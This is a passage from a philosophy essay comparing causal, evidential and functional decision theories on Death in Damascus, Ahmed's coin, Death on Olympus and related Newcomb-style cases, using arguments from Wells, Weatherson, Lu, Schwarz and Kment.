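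Schwarz would not count the causal decision theorist's need for a driver as a flaw. In his view, judging someone's acts by the plan he would have chosen in advance wrongly assumes that he could control all of them at once. Unless the man can bind himself tonight, he can't make himself toss the coin tomorrow, so using it is not yet one of his options. Schwarz also argues that in Newcomb Insurance the agent's preferences only appear to reverse between the two stages, and something similar is true here. Tonight the man prefers using the coin to going wherever he would pick, and he still does in the morning as he hands the coin back. He hands it back because his options are the particular cities, not "wherever I pick", and he rates both cities above the coin.

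## Whether refusing the coin is a mistake

If the man is choosing a city now, CDT tells him to refuse the coin, and a causal decision theorist can argue that refusing is right. She then has to answer the objection that about half the people who buy the coin live, while everyone who refuses it and faces a perfect predictor dies. Philosophers call this kind of argument "Why ain'cha rich?", after a taunt that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem aimed at people who take both.

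### Whether the refusers had worse options

Causal decision theorists have a well-known answer to the taunt, and Wells develops it in detail in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. He warns against stating the argument behind the taunt in terms of average returns. An act's average return is just the value EDT gives it, so to assume that rational acts have the highest average return is already to assume EDT. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT's advice is better.

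Wells rejects that explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she judged that you have blue eyes, and left it empty if not. Every month blue-eyed Blue takes only the closed box and nearly always makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue is richer because the observer rewards blue eyes, and would have been richer still by taking both boxes. Green could not have made any more. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same if the predictor uses a brain scan. People with a certain neural property tend to take one box, and the predictor rewards them in advance for having it.

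Lu similarly concedes that causal decision theorists will fare badly in Ahmed's case, but he blames the bad situation Death puts them in. He compares Death to a demon who punishes people for deliberating as CDT requires. People who buy the coin are in the same situation as people who refuse it, though. Wherever Death is, one city is worth 10, the other is worth 0, and the coin is worth 4.9 on average.

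Wells asks for more than equally good options. In his view a comparison is fair only if the results don't reflect systematic differences in the circumstances in which people chose. By a circumstance he means a dependency hypothesis, which in this case is just where Death is. To check this, take a thousand refusers who divide evenly between the cities, and a thousand buyers for whom Death picks a city at random. With a reliability of 0.99, we should expect these numbers to live:

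| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Went to Aleppo | 0 of 495 | 5 of 5 |
| Stayed in Damascus | 5 of 5 | 0 of 495 |
| Used the coin | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |

Death is in Aleppo for 500 of the refusers and 500 of the buyers, so the two groups face the same circumstances. Ten refusers live, compared with 500 buyers. By Wells's standard this looks like a fair comparison, and it favours buying.

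A causal decision theorist can reply by comparing the options within each column. When Death was in Aleppo, everyone who stayed in Damascus lived, but only half of the coin users did. When he was in Damascus, everyone who went to Aleppo lived. A statistician estimating how going to Aleppo affects survival would adjust for where Death was, as she would adjust a medical trial for how ill the patients already were. If she gave the two columns equal weight, she would find a survival rate of one half for Aleppo, the same as for the coin, but the coin also costs 0.1.

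This reply is consistent, but it differs from the one that worked in Newcomb's problem. There, each person who took both boxes made as much as anyone could have made in his place, so his choice doesn't explain his poverty. In Damascus, 990 refusers died in the city they chose and would have survived in the other. People who choose a city directly nearly always choose the wrong one, and the man knows this before he turns the merchant away. The adjusted figure of one half leaves out this correlation because CDT's formula always leaves out such correlations, but the formula isn't a separate reason to disregard the deaths.

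### Why Olympus is less troubling than the coin

Some version of CDT might find a way to buy the coin, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents Death on Olympus as a problem for that version too. Climbing the mountain pays $500 if Death is there and −$1 if he isn't. A causal decision theorist can answer that, wherever Death is, going to either city pays more than climbing, though only $1 more if he is in that city.

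People who climb still do better. If the predictor is perfect, they get $500 each, and everyone who chooses a city gets nothing. But Wells's explanation of the results in Newcomb's problem is much more plausible here than it was for the coin.

| | Those who do better | What else they could have had | Those who do worse | What else they could have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes: $1,000 | $0 |
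| Ahmed's coin | Buyers: 4.9 on average | 10 in one city, 0 in the other | Refusers: 0 | 10 in the other city, 4.9 on average with the coin |
| Death on Olympus | Climbers: $500 | $1,000 in either city | City-goers: $0 | $1,000 in the other city, −$1 on Olympus |

The climbers got $500, which was the worst they could do. So the gap between $500 and nothing partly reflects how much better their options were. This answer isn't as complete as it is in Newcomb's problem, since the city-goers could also have had $1,000. Still, someone who takes both boxes can refuse to climb for much the same reason. She can't refuse the coin for that reason, because neither city beats the coin in every place Death might be. Olympus counts against more versions of CDT than the coin does, but it gives someone unmoved by Newcomb's problem less reason to abandon the theory.

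### Games that followers of EDT lose

If average results settled which theory is right, they would count against EDT too, because Wells constructs a game in which its followers steadily lose money. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 bill if it lands tails. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Nobody would pay if that were the whole game, but Wells adds a light and a predictor who has foreseen whether you will pay for the box. If the box contains the cheque and she predicted that you would take it for free, she turned the light on. If the box contains the bill and she predicted that you would pay, she turned the light off. Otherwise she tossed a coin to decide. You can look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

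Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If you pay for the box, she predicted that you would. The light can then be on only if the box contains the cheque, so you are certain to gain $3,000. If you take the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill, and your average gain is about $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average, while taking the box for free is certain to lose $4,000, so EDT again recommends paying.

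A follower of EDT who foresees this will pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, and then take the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average each time she plays. A follower of CDT pays nothing and gains $1,000 on average. Everyone has the same opportunities, because a fair coin determines what is in the box.

Wells concludes that EDT is false, but his test also seems to count against CDT when its followers refuse the coin. He rejects the excuse that followers of EDT lose money only because they can't bind themselves to a plan, since followers of CDT can't either and still do better. The same answer applies to a causal decision theorist who buys the merchant's coin tonight and sells it back in the morning, since followers of EDT can't bind themselves either, yet they keep the coin and half of them live.

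In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports Ahmed's reply that Wells's comparison is unfair because the followers of the two theories start with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson points out that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where one player expects a full box and the other an empty one. To avoid the dispute, he offers a game in which the players have the same evidence when their theories disagree.

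The chooser sees the result of a fair coin flip and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted her strategy but hasn't seen the coin then guesses the result.

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should announce "Up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "Down", because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which gets her 44. But if she says "Down" after tails, the demon can infer from "Up" that the coin landed heads, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 over the whole game. A version of CDT that Gallow proposed in 2020 recommends "Up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from her announcement and has to guess, and she averages 127.

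Weatherson doesn't think this refutes EDT. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, EDT would do better on average. But the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, and that payoff doesn't affect what either recommends there. He concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use average results to argue against CDT.

The difficulty about the coin remains. In Weatherson's game, the follower of EDT loses because her choice after tails worsens her prospects after heads. After tails, she gets 44, while the follower of Gallow's theory gets 34 on average. The man in Damascus has no other branch that his choice could worsen. A defender of EDT could therefore limit the argument to how people fare from the choice in question. But that is again how EDT values acts, so the survival figures alone won't persuade a causal decision theorist. They are still a problem for her because her usual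 explanation of poor results doesn't fit them.

Weatherson leaves open whether theories that aren't consequentialist in his sense, such as Levinstein and Soares's, can use average results. If they can, defenders of FDT may appeal to the survival figures even if defenders of EDT may not. The case can't show which of the two theories is better, since both recommend buying the coin. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same verdict for EDT in a formal model, even when Death can toss a coin too.

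Wells's light probably does separate them. Soares and Levinstein's reasoning about the termite letter implies that a follower of FDT would look at the light and take the box for free, because her procedure affects the prediction and the light but not the cheque.

### The goalkeeper who shuts his eyes

Lu uses his two penalty kicks to argue that the man should refuse the coin. Lu thinks, and CDT implies, that the kicker should use the randomizing gadget against the goalkeeper who watches him, because that goalkeeper hasn't made his prediction yet and the gadget's electric shock will spoil it. Lu thinks the gadget would scar the kicker without helping him against the goalkeeper who has already chosen a side and shut his eyes.

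The verdict about the closed eyes is attractive, but perhaps for a reason that doesn't apply to Death. A goalkeeper with his eyes shut sounds like he is guessing. If he is, an ordinary kick already scores half the time, and EDT also recommends leaving the gadget alone. Lu says that this goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of penalties, but readers can easily imagine that he earned that record by watching the ball.

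Suppose instead that the goalkeeper had his eyes shut for the last thousand ordinary kicks and saved 990, although the kickers knew about his habit and tried to outwit him, and that he saved only 500 of another thousand from players who used the gadget. Our kicker has no reason to think that he is harder to predict than the ordinary kickers were. Leaving the gadget alone then seems to lose most of its appeal. Lu can still say that the shock won't change which way the goalkeeper dives, but CDT gives the same reason for refusing the coin, and the example was supposed to provide some independent support for refusing.

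Lu expects people to object that no goalkeeper could do this, and he replies that anyone who accepts Death's powers should accept the goalkeeper's. That seems fair, but then we have to imagine those powers in full, including for this kick. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a condition that such a stipulation needs in Newcomb's problem, which is that nothing the chooser knows while she deliberates should change her probability that the prediction is correct. An effective randomizer breaks this condition, because she knows the predictor can't foresee the result. So the kicker can apply the record of 99 in 100 to an ordinary kick but not to one with the gadget, and this difference is what he would get in return for the scar.

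Lu also has a psychological explanation for the coin's appeal. He thinks people find it hard to believe in a reliable prediction without half-believing that their choice affects it, and that this draws them both to the coin and to taking one box. Joyce instead thinks people are imagining a later pick. Lu's explanation does not easily account for someone who confidently takes both boxes and still wants the man to pay, because the same half-belief should have drawn her to one box.

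### When the fee is both arms

In the post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz tests the intuition with a harsher version of the case, in which the man must lose both arms to use the coin. Suppose that surviving without arms is worth 6 to him and that dying is worth 0 with or without them. Using the coin is then worth 3, while going to either city is worth 0.1 according to EDT. Of a thousand men who use the coin, about 500 survive without their arms. Of a thousand who refuse it, about ten survive with theirs.

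Many people would accept an amputation from a surgeon at those odds, so the size of the loss alone doesn't explain why the coin now looks doubtful. But the operation saves the patient's life, whereas the man's loss of his arms doesn't change where Death is, and he knows that he could live with both arms in one of the two cities. The same reason counts against paying 0.1 under CDT, and it becomes harder to ignore as the fee rises. Schwarz's example therefore casts doubt on EDT's claim that the man should pay anything up to the break-even fee, but it doesn't show that 0.1 is too much.

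If none of the man's options is rational, as Schwarz suggests, then buying the coin isn't the uniquely rational choice, and Ahmed's argument fails. But this wouldn't make it right to refuse. Schwarz also thinks going straight to a city is worse than using the coin, so the man who rides to Aleppo would be making a bigger mistake than the man who pays.

Solomon gives causal decision theorists another way to dismiss intuitions about unstable cases. They can say that people who want to take the envelope in the Frustrater are just averse to risk, and that risk aversion is irrational. This reply doesn't work for the coin, because the coin isn't a safe option.

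### Whether the past determines the choice

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a theory that agrees with EDT in some cases and CDT in others. He designed it for two other examples of Ahmed's and doesn't claim that it resolves "Dicing with Death", but we can apply it to the coin.

In one of those examples, you are certain that determinism is true, and you can raise your arm or keep it down. Either way, you are betting that the past and the laws of nature already determine that you will *not* raise it.

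| | Determined not to raise it | Determined to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

CDT recommends raising your arm, which is $9 better in each column. But if you raise it, you were determined to, and you lose $1, whereas you win $1 if you keep it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down. Kment thinks CDT goes wrong by giving weight to cases in which you raise your arm even though the past and the laws of nature rule it out. He holds that you should evaluate an act by assuming that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect.

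It follows that an act's utility is a weighted average:

$$U(a)=w_a\,V_{\text{det}}(a)+(1-w_a)\,U_{\text{undet}}(a)$$

The first value is the act's value under EDT, assuming that facts beyond your influence determine whether you do it. The second is its value under CDT, assuming that they don't. The weight *w* is your credence that such facts determine whether you do the act, given that the act is compatible with them.

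Kment limits his theory to cases where an act and the facts it doesn't affect together settle the outcome, so suppose the merchant will toss his coin whatever the man does. The coin is then worth 4.9 whether or not the past determines the man's choice. With a reliability of 0.99, going to Aleppo is worth 0.1 if the past determines his choice and 10*q* if it doesn't. At *q* = ½, the coin is worth more than going to Aleppo if *w* is above about 0.02. At *q* = 0.7, *w* has to be above about 0.3.

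This gives the man a principled reason to pay, but only if he thinks that something beyond his influence may completely determine his choice. If the past merely gives him a 99.99 per cent chance of going to one of the cities, it doesn't determine his choice, and under Kment's theory he should refuse the coin, just as he should under CDT.

Kment considers this kind of objection for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and your credence that the closed box is full is one half. While you are certain that nothing determines your choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, however close the past comes to determining it. Once you are certain that something does determine it, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant credences jump too, since only the act you will actually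 do is then compatible with the facts. This explains why the values jump on his theory, but it is hard to see why the man in Damascus should care about the difference between a chance of 0.9999 and certainty, when nearly all refusers die in both cases.

The theory also recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem if you are certain that the past determines your choice, and by the same reasoning it would recommend climbing Olympus. Kment accepts the result about Newcomb's problem. He restricts the principle that an act is better if it does better in every state to cases where assuming that one of the acts is possible would not change your credences in the states. A causal decision theorist who bought the coin for Kment's reasons would therefore have to give up her argument for taking both boxes whenever she was certain that the past had determined her choice.
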